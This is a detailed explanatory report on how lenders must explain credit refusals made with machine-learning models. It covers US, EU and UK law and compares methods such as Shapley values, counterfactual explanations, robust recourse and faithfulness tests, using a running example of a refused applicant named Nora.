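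Withdrawing the circulars also changed less law than the headlines might suggest, because they were never binding. CFPB's *About Consumer Financial Protection Circulars* describes them as policy statements that impose no legal requirements on outside parties. Their main points came from the Act, Regulation B and the commentary, all of which still apply. CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* still had the same wording on reasons in late August 2026. Nothing in it exempts complex models, and a separate comment on the sample forms warns lenders against ticking the closest listed reason. Applicants can still sue. "The law is still the law," said Diane Thompson of the National Consumer Law Center, a non-profit that supports consumers' lawyers, adding that lawyers could go on citing the old guidance for its reasoning.

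Lenders did gain some leeway. Regulation B requires accurate reasons but has no specific rule on validating a post-hoc explanation, and it does not mention professions or shopping habits. A lender that gives "insufficient projected income" as its reason can now argue that this is specific enough without contradicting any current federal guidance. A court might well disagree, but an applicant has to suspect the real reason before she can bring the case.

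Some people in the industry seem unaware that the guidance was withdrawn, or believe that it has been reinstated. In *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, Liput (2026) told mortgage lenders that the CFPB had issued a "Circular 2026-03" on 5 May 2026. At the start of December, the agency's list of releases, *Recent updates*, showed no circular from 2026. Liput's description, including the point about "uninterpretable" models, closely matches Circular 2022-03. The number is probably a mistake, in which case the article presented withdrawn guidance as new.

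### Massachusetts and the drop-down menu

Two months after the CFPB withdrew its circulars, Massachusetts settled a case about the same duty with the student lender Earnest. The state's Attorney General treated Earnest's alleged breaches of ECOA as unfair or deceptive practices under state consumer protection law. The office had already advised in April 2024 that existing law covers AI, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025).

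Much of the alleged trouble came from the drop-down menu from which Earnest's employees chose one to three reasons when they turned someone down by hand. At various times the menu lacked some of the educational factors in Earnest's models, which included the rank of the applicant's school and the type of degree. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged that employees picked another reason when the true one was missing. An applicant whose school had counted against her might therefore have received a letter that gave a different reason. The complexity of the model did not cause this failure, and Earnest could have corrected it by adding the missing reasons to the menu.

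The settlement went further than federal law. Regulation B requires accurate reasons but leaves the choice of model to the lender. Earnest, which denied the allegations, agreed to adopt methods to ensure that it uses interpretable models for underwriting and to be able to validate every reason on every notice. The settlement binds only Earnest and does not define "interpretable", so a dispute over whether a particular set of decision trees qualifies would be hard to resolve from its text.

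A lender can give a clear reason for a refusal and still break the law. Until June 2023, Earnest automatically refused applicants who were neither US citizens nor green card holders. That rule was easy to explain, but the Attorney General alleged that it risked discriminating by national origin.

### Lawful reasons with unequal effects

The notice was meant to help expose discrimination, but a list of neutral-sounding factors seldom does so alone. For almost fifty years, Regulation B also recognised an "effects test", or disparate impact. Under this test, a lender could break the law without intending to discriminate if a neutral practice harmed a protected group more than others. The lender could defend the practice by showing that it served a legitimate business need that a less harmful practice could not meet as well.

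A CFPB rule that took effect on 21 July 2026 removed this test from Regulation B. Under the new commentary, a neutral factor is unlawful only if it is a proxy for a protected characteristic and someone designed or applied it intending to favour or harm people because of that characteristic. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, the agency interprets the Act's ban on discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics as referring to motives, not results. The agency also argued that liability for results could push lenders into balancing applicants by race, which might be unconstitutional.

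NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* makes the opposing argument. When Congress extended the credit act in 1976, the Supreme Court had already accepted claims based on a practice's effects under employment law, and a Senate report at the time cited the Court's decision with approval. Regulators of both parties then kept the effects test for decades. The CFPB's critics have the stronger historical argument, although its reading of the text is simpler. Courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute, so the new rule will not settle the question.

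An intention test suits machine learning badly, because nobody at Nora's lender chose to penalise high credit use combined with a short history. If a combination like that correlates closely with race, the lender may be using a proxy for race that nobody intended. Nora's letter would accurately and lawfully list credit use and account age, but she could not tell from it that the combination affected one group more than another.

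Some claims about effects are still possible. The Fair Housing Act allows them for mortgages, and states including New York and Illinois have their own fair lending laws. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) asks a federal court in Washington to strike down the new rule. Two of the other plaintiffs, BLDS and SolasAI, are companies that test lending models for discrimination. The rule did not change the duty to give reasons.

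### Automated refusals under EU data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied in the EU since 2018, contains no general duty to explain a refused loan. Under Article 22, a company may let software alone make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects only if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on the contract or on consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give her view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers long disputed whether that meant a general description of the system or an explanation of her own case.

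Two judgments of the Court of Justice of the European Union have settled much of this. The first, in case C-634/21, came in December 2023 and involved SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. A lender had refused an applicant a loan after receiving a negative assessment from SCHUFA. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had worked out the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and a broad outline of the method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

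The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It read "decision" broadly and noted the referring court's finding that an insufficient score led banks to refuse consumer loans in almost every case. It was also concerned that SCHUFA's view would leave a gap in protection. The bureau would owe no explanation because it made no decision, and the bank usually could not give one because it did not know how the score was calculated. The ruling closed that gap by placing the duty on the bureau, which has the information. It left open how heavily a lender must rely on a score to "draw strongly" on it, which matters for banks that use a bureau's score as one feature among hundreds.

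The SCHUFA ruling also did not decide how much a company has to explain, as Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* points out. That question came up in C-203/22, over a mobile phone contract that would have cost €10 a month. According to SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025), the operator refused a customer, CK, because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court decided that Dun & Bradstreet had not given her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment, or at least had not properly justified failing to do so. The court responsible for enforcing that decision then asked what exactly the company had to disclose.

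In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU required an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data to reach the result. datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* quotes the passage, which also requires the explanation to be concise, intelligible and easy to obtain. Sending her the algorithm or a detailed description of every computing step would not meet this requirement, because an ordinary person could not follow either. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have led to a different result.

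That suggestion resembles a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have to change for the decision to be different. It suits a complex model fairly well, because nobody has to divide the score among the features. A lender with the two-tree model can change Nora's 82% to 80%, run the model again and see her estimated risk drop from 26% to 10%, which is below the cutoff. If it removes her late payment instead, the risk falls only to 18% and she is still refused. Both statements are exactly true of the model. An American lender could name the same two factors without telling her that only the first change would have got her the loan.

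Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy. The Court ruled that if a company claims an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much, if any, the applicant may see. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* describes this as a process behind closed doors. A country cannot have a law that normally refuses access whenever a trade secret is at stake, as Austria did.

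German regulators have fined firms for failing to explain why they refused applicants credit. In May 2023 the Berlin data protection commissioner fined a bank €300,000 after it automatically refused a credit card to a man with a high regular income and a good SCHUFA score. When he asked why, the bank described its scoring process in general terms and would not tell him what had counted against him. In 2025 the Hamburg authority fined a financial company about €492,000 after it refused credit cards to several customers with good credit standing and then failed to answer their questions adequately. In both cases, the automated refusals might have been lawful if the firm had explained them properly.

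### Newer European rights

The GDPR rights are weakest when a person has a real part in the decision. If an underwriter considers the model's score together with other evidence and decides independently, the decision is no longer solely automated. Two newer laws can apply even then. The Consumer Credit Directive of 2023, which has applied through national laws since 20 November 2026, covers most consumer loans up to €100,000 but not mortgages. Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that rely on high-risk AI systems, which include most AI used to assess people's creditworthiness.

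| Rule | When it applies | What the applicant can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Software alone makes a significant decision, or produces a score on which the lender draws strongly | The procedure and principles the company applied to her data |
| GDPR, Article 22 | The same | Human intervention and a chance to contest the decision, where the company relies on a contract or consent |
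| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | The credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data, even if a person decides | A clear explanation of the assessment, its logic and its effect on the decision; a chance to give her view; a review |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The lender decides on the basis of a high-risk system's output, with a significant effect that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights | The role of the AI system and the main elements of the decision |
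| US Regulation B, for comparison | Any adverse action on credit | The principal reasons |

For an ordinary loan applicant, the directive provides the most useful of the European rights. It applies even if only some of the processing was automated, so she doesn't have to argue about whether a human was sufficiently involved. It also combines the explanation with a review of the decision, which American law does not offer. If the lender refuses her, it has to tell her that it used automated processing and how she can contest the result. Courts have yet to decide how detailed the explanation must be, though CK's case is an obvious starting point.

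The date when Article 86 takes effect is less certain. EU lawmakers moved the main duties for high-risk systems used in lending, including human oversight, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The European Commission's November 2025 proposal for the delay listed the first three sections of Chapter III of the Act. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so under that wording it would still apply from 2 August 2026. However, the article that classifies systems as high-risk is in the delayed sections. A lender could argue that no credit model is legally high-risk before December 2027, so the right covers no credit decisions until then. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the Act's list of high-risk uses, which already includes credit scoring.

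Article 86 makes little difference for most consumer loans, because it applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. It could matter more for mortgages, which the Consumer Credit Directive does not cover, when an underwriter makes the final decision with the help of a model.

### The United Kingdom's looser rules

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but has since relaxed the part on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which came into force on 5 February 2026. Under the old article, a lender needed a contract, a law or the applicant's explicit consent before it could let software make a significant decision alone. Now it can generally rely on other legal grounds, such as its own legitimate interests. Strict limits remain for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records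 or ethnic origin.

When a lending decision is made with "no meaningful human involvement", the lender must give the applicant information about it, let them make representations and contest the result, and provide human intervention. An employee who approves whatever the screen shows should not count as meaningful involvement, though the Act does not specify how much thought or authority the employee needs.

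The new articles do not require a list of principal reasons. As in the EU, an applicant can still ask for meaningful information about the logic. But British courts do not have to follow the SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet judgments, because the Court of Justice delivered both after the UK had left the EU. A British lender can therefore more easily argue than a lender in Berlin or Vienna that a general description of its scoring system is a sufficient answer to Nora.

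## How lenders compute the reasons for a refusal

To name the principal reasons for a refusal, a lender compares the applicant with a reference applicant and divides the difference in their scores among the facts on file. On a scorecard, the lender subtracts one applicant's points for each fact from the other's. Gradient-boosted trees don't assign separate points to each fact, so the lender computes a post-hoc explanation to divide the difference.

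### Subtraction on a scorecard

Developers usually base scorecard points on a statistic called weight of evidence. For a category such as "more than 80% of credit drawn", they divide the share of defaulters who fall into it by the share of other borrowers who do, then take the logarithm. If 30% of defaulters and 10% of the others had drawn that much, the weight of evidence is ln 3, or 1.1. A regression then sets a multiplier for each fact to allow for overlap between the facts. As Sudjianto and Burakov point out, someone who has drawn 85% of her credit gets the same value for that fact whether she has a spotless fifteen-year file or a two-year file with recent missed payments.

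That rigidity makes the reasons easy to compute. In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) split the gap between a refused and an approved applicant into a sum with one term per feature, equal to the feature's coefficient times the difference in its value. The lender still has to choose the comparison. On Nora's scorecard notice, that choice determined whether drawn credit or the late payment came first.

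This stops working when the model gives two facts an additional effect in combination, because the lender then has to decide how much of that effect to attribute to each fact.

### The Shapley value

The most common rule for dividing a joint effect comes from game theory. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley asked how players who win something together should share it. His rule gives each player the average of what that player adds, over every order in which the players could have joined. In lending, the players are features, and the winnings are the difference in log odds between the refused applicant and the reference profile. The Shapley value of feature *k* is

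φₖ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*K* − |*S*| − 1)! / *K*! ] × [ *f*(*S* + *k*) − *f*(*S*) ]

Here *K* is the number of features. The sum runs over every set *S* of features that leaves out *k*, including the empty set, and |*S*| is the number of features in *S*. *f*(*S*) is the model's output for a hybrid applicant with the refused applicant's values for the features in *S* and the reference profile's values for the rest. The fraction is the proportion of all orders in which exactly the features in *S* change before *k*.

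In the two-tree model, an approved applicant with an older file, little credit drawn and no late payments has log odds of −2.5 (a risk of 8%). Nora's log odds are −1.05, a gap of 1.45. Switching to Nora's credit use adds 0.3 if the hybrid has the older file and 1.1 if it has Nora's short one. With three features, the fraction is 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each single feature and 1/3 for the pair. Credit use therefore gets 0.3/3 + 0.3/6 + 1.1/6 + 1.1/3 = 0.7. File age gets 0.3 and the late payment 0.45, so the three shares add up to the gap.

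The shares always add up in this way. Features with identical effects get equal shares, and a feature that never changes the output gets nothing. Shapley proved that only his rule has all these properties and one more, which concerns adding games together. The calculation is easier than the number of orders suggests, because different orders pass through the same hybrids. Ten features have millions of orders but only 1,024 hybrids. Nair and colleagues consider the method practical for up to about 20 features, at which point it requires scoring roughly a million hybrids.

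This version, Baseline Shapley, replaces missing features with the values of one reference profile. The better-known SHAP method averages over the values those features take among other people, which takes longer to compute exactly. Another popular method, LIME, fits a linear formula to the model's behaviour close to the applicant. Nair and colleagues reject it for notices because the formula may not fit when the refused applicant and the approved reference profile are far apart.

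### The Wells Fargo procedure

In the procedure of Nair and colleagues, the lender groups its model's features into a few factors that it can name to an applicant and picks an approved reference profile. It then uses Baseline Shapley to divide the difference between the applicant's score and the reference profile's score among the factors, and gives the factors with the largest shares as the reasons. Nair and colleagues worked at the US bank Wells Fargo, which later applied for a patent on the procedure (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026, *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*).

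To show this, Nair and colleagues simulated 50,000 credit card customers with ten features, trained a neural network on them and refused anyone with an estimated default risk above 25%. Their reference profile had the 75th-percentile value of every feature and an estimated risk of 1.6%. These are the shares, in log odds, for two refused applicants.

| Factor | Applicant with 29% risk | Applicant with 86% risk |
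|---|---|---|
| Age of first credit account | 1.93 | 1.79 |
| Missed payments and amounts past due | 0 | 4.48 |
| Recent credit inquiries | 1.17 | 0 |
| Balances owed | 0.13 | −0.33 |
| Share of credit used | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| Total gap | 3.24 | 5.91 |

The notice to the lower-risk applicant would list a short credit history and recent inquiries as the reasons. The notice to the higher-risk applicant would list missed payments and a short credit history.

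The grouping matters because credit features overlap. The network used one count of inquiries over the past year and another of inquiries for card applications over two years. Scored separately, they received 1.01 and 0.19, so the second looked trivial even though the applicant had made four card applications and the reference profile had none. Changing overlapping features separately can also create impossible profiles, such as someone with two accounts 60 days late but no account 30 days late. The training data contains no such people, so the model's output for them is unreliable.

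A lender can't avoid this by computing a share for each feature and adding them up afterwards. For the riskier applicant, the two balance features received a total of −0.17 when treated separately and −0.33 as a group. Grouping also makes the reasons vaguer. Sudjianto and Burakov group a borrower's card limit, balance and percentage of credit used, because the percentage is the balance divided by the limit. If this group counts against someone, its share doesn't show whether the balance was too high or the limit too low.

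Nair and colleagues also argue that some models are poorly suited to explanation, however carefully the lender divides the gap. They constrained their network so that six of the ten features could move the risk only in the expected direction. More missed payments, for example, could never lower it. They object to trees because the output moves in steps. Two nearly identical applicants on either side of a step can get very different scores, and they see no way to justify that to the one who is refused. Nora is an example, since two percentage points of drawn credit decide her case. Nair and colleagues accept that the steps may be small in a model with hundreds of trees. A scorecard that sorts people into categories also has steps.

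### Two facts that count only together

Shanklin and colleagues accept that the procedure divides the gap exactly, but question whether the largest shares are the right reasons to give. In their example, a short credit history and high credit use add 4 to the log odds only when they occur together. Delinquency (missed payments) adds 3 and inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other factors.

| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in log odds if only this factor improves |
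|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High credit use | 2 | 4 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would list delinquency and inquiries. Yet the applicant would gain more by fixing either of the other two problems, because that would remove their entire joint effect. If the credit bureau had recorded her credit use wrongly, nothing in the notice would prompt her to check it.

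Ranking factors by the last column would not always work. Suppose a model adds 4 if either of two facts is present, and an applicant has both. Correcting only one changes nothing, so this ranking would give neither as a reason, while the Shapley value would give each a share of 2. Shanklin and colleagues therefore don't propose a replacement. They argue that the Wells Fargo ranking is right only if a principal reason is a factor with a large share of responsibility for the gap, and Regulation B does not define it that way. A lender could avoid the omission in their example by giving all four reasons, the most the commentary considers useful, but real models often have more than four factors. The example proves that the two rankings can conflict, but not how often they do in real lending.

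### Choosing the comparison

The reference profile can change the reasons even when the model and the applicant stay the same. Here are Nora's Shapley values in the two-tree model against three applicants whom the lender would approve.

| Approved applicant | Credit use | File age | Late payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older file, little credit drawn, no late payment | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| Older file, more than 80% drawn, no late payment | 0 | 0.7 | 0.45 |
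| Young file, little credit drawn, one late payment | 1.1 | 0 | 0 |

Credit use counts most against her in the first and third comparisons. It doesn't count against her in the second, because the applicant she is compared with had used just as much of their credit. The figures in each row add up exactly to the difference between the two scores.

The CFPB commentary describes comparing an applicant either with people who barely passed or with all applicants. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) observe in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that neither comparison measures the distance to the cutoff itself, and that it is unclear whether lenders use these methods. Nair and colleagues describe a common practice of comparing applicants with someone who has the best or nearly the best value of every feature. They think a percentile such as the median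 is more reasonable, and they also mention using the nearest point at which the applicant would be approved.

Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference profile close to the cutoff, since a notice explains why the lender refused someone instead of approving her. In the Wells Fargo demonstration, the applicant with a 29% risk needed to lower her log odds by only 0.22 to get under the 25% cutoff. The explanation divided a gap of 3.24, more than fourteen times as large, because the reference profile was much safer than the lender required. Its reasons therefore describe how she differs from an excellent customer, and those differences may not be why she failed to qualify.

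A lender that compares refused applicants with those who barely passed still has to choose which of the latter to use. Sudjianto and Burakov tested two ways of choosing them in their simulated credit data. They took approved applicants whose log odds were within 0.3 of the cutoff, compared each refused applicant with 50 of them, and averaged the Shapley values. In one version they picked the 50 at random. In the other they picked those who most often landed in the same final groups of the model's trees as the refused applicant, and were therefore similar in the features the model used.

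One simulated applicant had an account at least 90 days past due and had drawn 53% of a $30,809 credit limit.

| | Random near-passing applicants | Similar near-passing applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share with any delinquency | 54% | 100% |
| Average credit drawn | 53% | 27% |
| Applicant's Shapley value for delinquency | 1.87 | 0.61 |
| For credit limit, balance and use | −0.07 | 1.14 |
| For file age | 0.40 | 0.00 |
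| Total gap, including other factors | 1.76 | 1.75 |

When the applicant is compared with the random group, delinquency is the leading reason for her refusal, and her credit use slightly helps her. Everyone in the similar group has a delinquency, so hers stands out less in that comparison and credit use becomes the leading reason. The random comparison also makes file age her second reason, although her oldest account is more than 24 years old. In this simulation, younger files were safer at high credit use. A notice listing only "age of oldest account" would reflect the model correctly but mislead her about why the age of her file counted against her.

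They chose this applicant because her case was extreme, but changing the comparison group changed the leading reason for 32% of refused applicants. Replacing the trained model with the true risks they had programmed into the simulation changed it for only about 7%. Switching to either of two other programs for building boosted trees changed it in 3% to 6% of cases. In this simulation, at least, the lender's choice of comparison group affected the reasons much more than the model's errors did.

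Lenders could reasonably use either group. Comparing the applicant with the random group highlights the worst mark on her record, which she may feel entitled to know about. Comparing her with the similar group shows what people with a record like hers did differently, which can point her to something she can change, such as a card balance, rather than a missed payment she can't undo. The choice also gives lenders some control over what they disclose, because a lender could avoid mentioning a factor by finding a comparison group in which it was common, and the shares would still add up.

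### What would have to change

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed explaining a refusal by describing a change that would have led to approval, rather than by dividing the score. In its example, a lender tells an applicant that it refused her because she earned £30,000 and would have lent to her if she had earned £45,000.

To find such a statement, a program looks for an imaginary applicant *x*′ who is as close as possible to the real applicant *x* but gets the desired output *y*′. It minimises

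λ(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

The first term penalises missing the desired output, and the second is the distance between the two applicants. The program solves the problem repeatedly, increasing λ until the output is close enough to *y*′. Wachter and colleagues suggest measuring the distance as

*d*(*x*, *x*′) = Σ |*x*ₖ − *x*′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ is the feature's median absolute deviation, the median distance between people's values and the middle value. Dividing by it puts dollars and years on one scale. Adding absolute differences, instead of squared ones, tends to produce answers that change only a few features. The optimisers they used rely on smooth changes in the output, so for trees a program has to search the dividing lines instead.

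Suppose an applicant could qualify either by earning $8,000 more a year or by staying another year in her job. If the median absolute deviations are $5,000 and one year, the distances are 1.6 and 1, and the program recommends staying in the job. At another lender, incomes vary more and their median absolute deviation is $10,000, so the distance for income is 0.8 and the program recommends earning more. Yet both lenders would accept either change, and her circumstances are the same. Barocas and colleagues call scales of this kind somewhat arbitrary, because they depend on the spread of other people's data and not on how hard each change would be for her.

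Wachter and colleagues tried the method on a model that predicted law students' grades, and the choice of distance changed the results. With an ordinary squared distance, one student's counterfactual required a previous grade average of 8.4, on a scale that normally ends near 4. With the distance above, only entrance exam scores changed for three of the five students. For the two Black students, the counterfactuals also changed their race to white, which showed that the model used race. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't prove that a model ignores race, since it describes only one way to change the result.

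### What the advice takes for granted

A counterfactual changes one or two features and holds the rest fixed, which people usually can't do. In the two-tree model, removing Nora's late payment would not get her approved. Making her credit file a year older would not either, as her risk would be 15%. But if she waits a year and pays on time, both features will change and her risk will fall to 10%. A search for the smallest change would return the two-percentage-point change in credit use, not the option of waiting.

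Changing one feature can change another, sometimes for the worse. Barocas and colleagues imagine an applicant who is told to increase his income. If he takes a better-paid job, his length of employment drops to zero and the lender may refuse him again. If he waits for a raise, his length of employment grows in the meantime, so he may need less extra income than the lender told him. He may not know that length of employment counts, since the explanation left it out.

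Barocas and colleagues raise other problems that a lender could partly fix. If a model favours people with two to four years in a job over those with five, an applicant advised to stay longer in a job could stay too long. The lender could prevent this by constraining the model so that an increase in any one feature always counts in the same direction. The advice also depends on the loan's interest rate, because an applicant may need to make different changes to qualify at a high rate than at a low one. A lender that chooses which rate to base the advice on could choose the most profitable one.

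A lender cannot easily tell which change would suit a particular applicant without knowing about their health, family and plans, and collecting that information would invade their privacy. The lender could offer several alternatives and let the applicant choose, but offering enough of them would reveal the model.

Wachter and colleagues acknowledged that their method treats features as independent. They defended this partly by noting that people can use counterfactuals to look for mistakes in their data. This is a good defence when someone is looking for mistakes, because a bureau can record their credit use wrongly without affecting anything else in the file. But it does not help an applicant who wants to know what to do next.

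Useful advice can also be an incomplete account of the refusal. Because a counterfactual identifies the easiest changes, it may omit whatever counted most against the applicant, especially if she can't change it. She might then believe that she largely controlled the result. Barocas and colleagues therefore think that a notice meant to justify a decision may need to include the factors that useful advice would leave out.

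### Advice and the next model

Researchers call advice actionable if it involves changing only features that a person can change, which rules out advice to be younger. Actionable advice may still be beyond a particular applicant's means. About 7% of the people who enrolled in the Apple Card programme for declined applicants had been approved by the time of the New York regulator's report. This is weak evidence of how well the programme's instructions worked, because some people had perhaps only just joined and some might have been approved anyway.

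Following advice takes time, and the lender may replace its model in the meantime. If a new sample of past loans moves the dividing line from 80% of credit drawn to 74%, Nora could pay her balances down to 80%, apply again and be refused. Researchers have therefore developed "robust" advice, which recommends changes large enough to satisfy most of the models the lender might use next. Nora might have to go down to 60%, for example. *Optimal Robust Recourse with Lᵖ-Bounded Model Change* (2025) notes that this protection can make the advice substantially harder to follow. It gives a method for finding the least demanding robust advice, but only for models built on a weighted sum of features, such as scorecards.

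In *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026) examined the drawbacks of robust advice on 39 datasets, including two sets of real credit records and one of simulated loans. They split each dataset in half, trained a model on the first half and generated advice for the people it turned down. They then trained possible replacement models on the second half and counted how often these models would accept someone who had followed the advice exactly.

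Advice that was more likely to stay valid after the model was updated generally also widened the differences between groups in how much people had to change. Replacement models tend to make the same decision about people who resemble many past successes, and those people mostly come from the majority. Robust advice therefore pushes everyone towards the majority's pattern, and people from other groups have to change more to match it. In some runs, the differences kept growing after the advice had stopped becoming more reliable.

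Ganesh and colleagues propose that the lender should take on some of this burden. Several models can be about equally accurate, so the lender could train a number of them and adopt the one that accepts the most applicants who followed past advice. If each model has a probability *p* of accepting an applicant who followed her advice, the chance that at least one of *k* independently chosen models accepts her is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. If *p* is 50%, using three models raises that chance to 87.5%. That calculation is for one person, but a lender has to use the same model for everyone. In the experiments, choosing the best of ten models still increased the share of advice that led to acceptance, and choosing from a hundred increased it further, but some applicants who had followed their advice were refused.

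Both halves of each dataset came from the same population, so the experiments don't show what would happen after a recession or a change in the kinds of people who apply. According to Barocas and colleagues, Wachter and colleagues have argued for a stricter rule, under which the law would treat a counterfactual as a promise and an applicant who made the changes would get the loan whatever the new model predicted. That would fully protect Nora from a change in the lender's model, but it would oblige the lender to make some loans that it now expected to lose money on. The promise would also bind only the lender that made it, so if Nora paid her balances down to 80% and applied to a competitor, she would face a different model and cutoff.

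## Tests of whether the computed reasons are true and useful

Suppose Nora's letter lists her credit use and late payment as the reasons for the refusal. The letter could describe the model's calculation accurately even if the model was wrong about her, and she might still learn nothing that helps her get a loan. Some researchers measure faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model did. Others study whether an explanation can reveal a wrong decision, or whether people can act on it.

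### Explanation tools on real credit records

Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) evaluated commercial explanation tools for lending in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, published for FinRegLab and Stanford's business school. They knew of no other independent public test of such tools at the time. They used records from one of the three main US credit bureaus on about 650,000 people who had applied for a credit card between November 2011 and May 2012. They trained four models on roughly half of these records to predict serious card delinquency or bankruptcy within two years.

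| Model | Features | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 44 | 0.820 |
| Small neural network | 44 | 0.802 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 652 | 0.871 |
| Larger neural network | 652 | 0.860 |

Four of the seven participating technology companies added their own models, with AUCs between 0.844 and 0.871. The researchers then picked 3,000 applicants for whom the boosted trees predicted a default risk above 10%, and treated them as refused. They asked five companies to identify the four features that had counted most against each applicant, and ran four open-source tools on the same task.

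Nobody knows the true reasons for a complex model's output, so the researchers could not check the computed reasons against them. Instead, they looked for other applicants who resembled the refused applicant on the four named features and checked whether the model would refuse them as well. They also changed the named features in the applicant's favour and checked whether this lowered her estimated risk more than changing randomly chosen features, or features closely correlated with the named ones.

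Some tools did well on both simple and complex models, while others did no better than choosing features at random. All the successful tools used SHAP, the relative of the Shapley value described in the previous section, and named the features with the largest positive values. The weaker tools used LIME or ranked SHAP values by absolute size, and they struggled mostly with the complex models. Ranking by absolute size mixes facts that helped an applicant with facts that hurt her. In the Wells Fargo demonstration, the higher-risk applicant's balances had a share of −0.33, so they counted in her favour, but ranking by absolute size would make them the third reason for refusing her.

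The successful tools chose many of the same features for the same applicant, and they overlapped little with the unsuccessful ones. Much of the disagreement among the successful tools came from fine distinctions in the data. A complex model may treat mortgage payments that were 30, 60 and 90 days late as three features, and two tools may pick different ones. Most of these differences disappeared once the researchers grouped related features. A letter to the applicant would probably say "mortgage delinquency" in either case. The unsuccessful tools also tended to fail in similar ways, so agreement between two tools is poor evidence that either is right.

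A lender can also try several methods and report the most harmless-looking reason. According to *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), outsiders may be unable to distinguish this practice from ordinary variation.

The evaluation is good evidence that some tools can find features that matter to a model, even one with 652 features. It is less useful to a lender choosing a supplier, because the researchers agreed to hide which company achieved which result. They also could not test how lenders turn four features into the reasons that applicants read in the letter, because the credit bureau required them to conceal the names of some features. The true reasons were unknown, so a tool could do much better than random choice and still miss the feature that mattered most.

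### Why faithfulness tests contradict each other

Even for the successful tools, the two tests gave different impressions of how much the named features mattered. Most applicants who resembled the refused person on those features would also have failed, which suggests that the features were decisive. But changing them lowered the estimated risk only modestly. The researchers attributed this to correlation. People who are alike on four features tend to be alike on many others, but changing only those four leaves the overlapping features unchanged.

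Shanklin and colleagues prove that three common measures can each prefer a different explanation of the same output. Their example uses an invented model with four yes-or-no features, which can be read as four marks against an applicant. An applicant with marks A, B, C and D has a risk score of 20. Removing only one mark lowers the score by 12 for A, 3 for B, 2 for C and 1 for D. Three rival explanations give the marks the following importance.

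| | A | B | C | D | Two reasons named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation 1 | 12 | 3 | 2 | 1 | A and B |
| Explanation 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | B and C |
| Explanation 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | C and D |

Infidelity is the average squared difference between these numbers and the actual fall in the score when each mark is removed. Sufficiency is the number of points lost when only the two named marks are kept, so a low figure means that those marks nearly account for the score by themselves. Comprehensiveness is the number of points lost when only the two named marks are removed, so a high figure means that the score depended on them.

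| | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| Explanation 2 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| Explanation 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation does better on one test. Mark A has a large effect when the other three are present, but the pair A and B produces a score of only 1 by itself, while the pair C and D produces 6. More careful measurement would not remove the conflict, because all nine figures are exact.

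Shanklin and colleagues trace the problem to ambiguity in the explanations themselves. "Share of credit used" on a refusal letter could mean that the applicant would have scored better if she had used less of her credit, or that her credit use was enough for a refusal regardless of the rest of her file. One of these can be true of the model while the other is false, so a supplier that advertises its tool as faithful hasn't said which one it tested.

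A bank can also easily choose a test that its tool can't fail. Shanklin and colleagues show that the Wells Fargo procedure always ranks first on one measure. This measure is the correlation between the fall in the score when a group of factors changes and the proportion of the notice's reasons in that group, with the groups weighted as in the Shapley formula. A bank that validated the procedure with this measure would confirm only that the arithmetic was correct.

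They recommend picking the test that fits the explanation's purpose. An applicant checking her credit report for mistakes needs to know what happens if one entry changes. An investigator who suspects that a lender relies on applicants' education would do better to remove all the education features at once, since removing one at a time could make each look unimportant. A refusal letter in the United States is supposed to serve both purposes, and Regulation B does not specify which test the letter's reasons must pass.

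### Accurate reasons for a wrong decision

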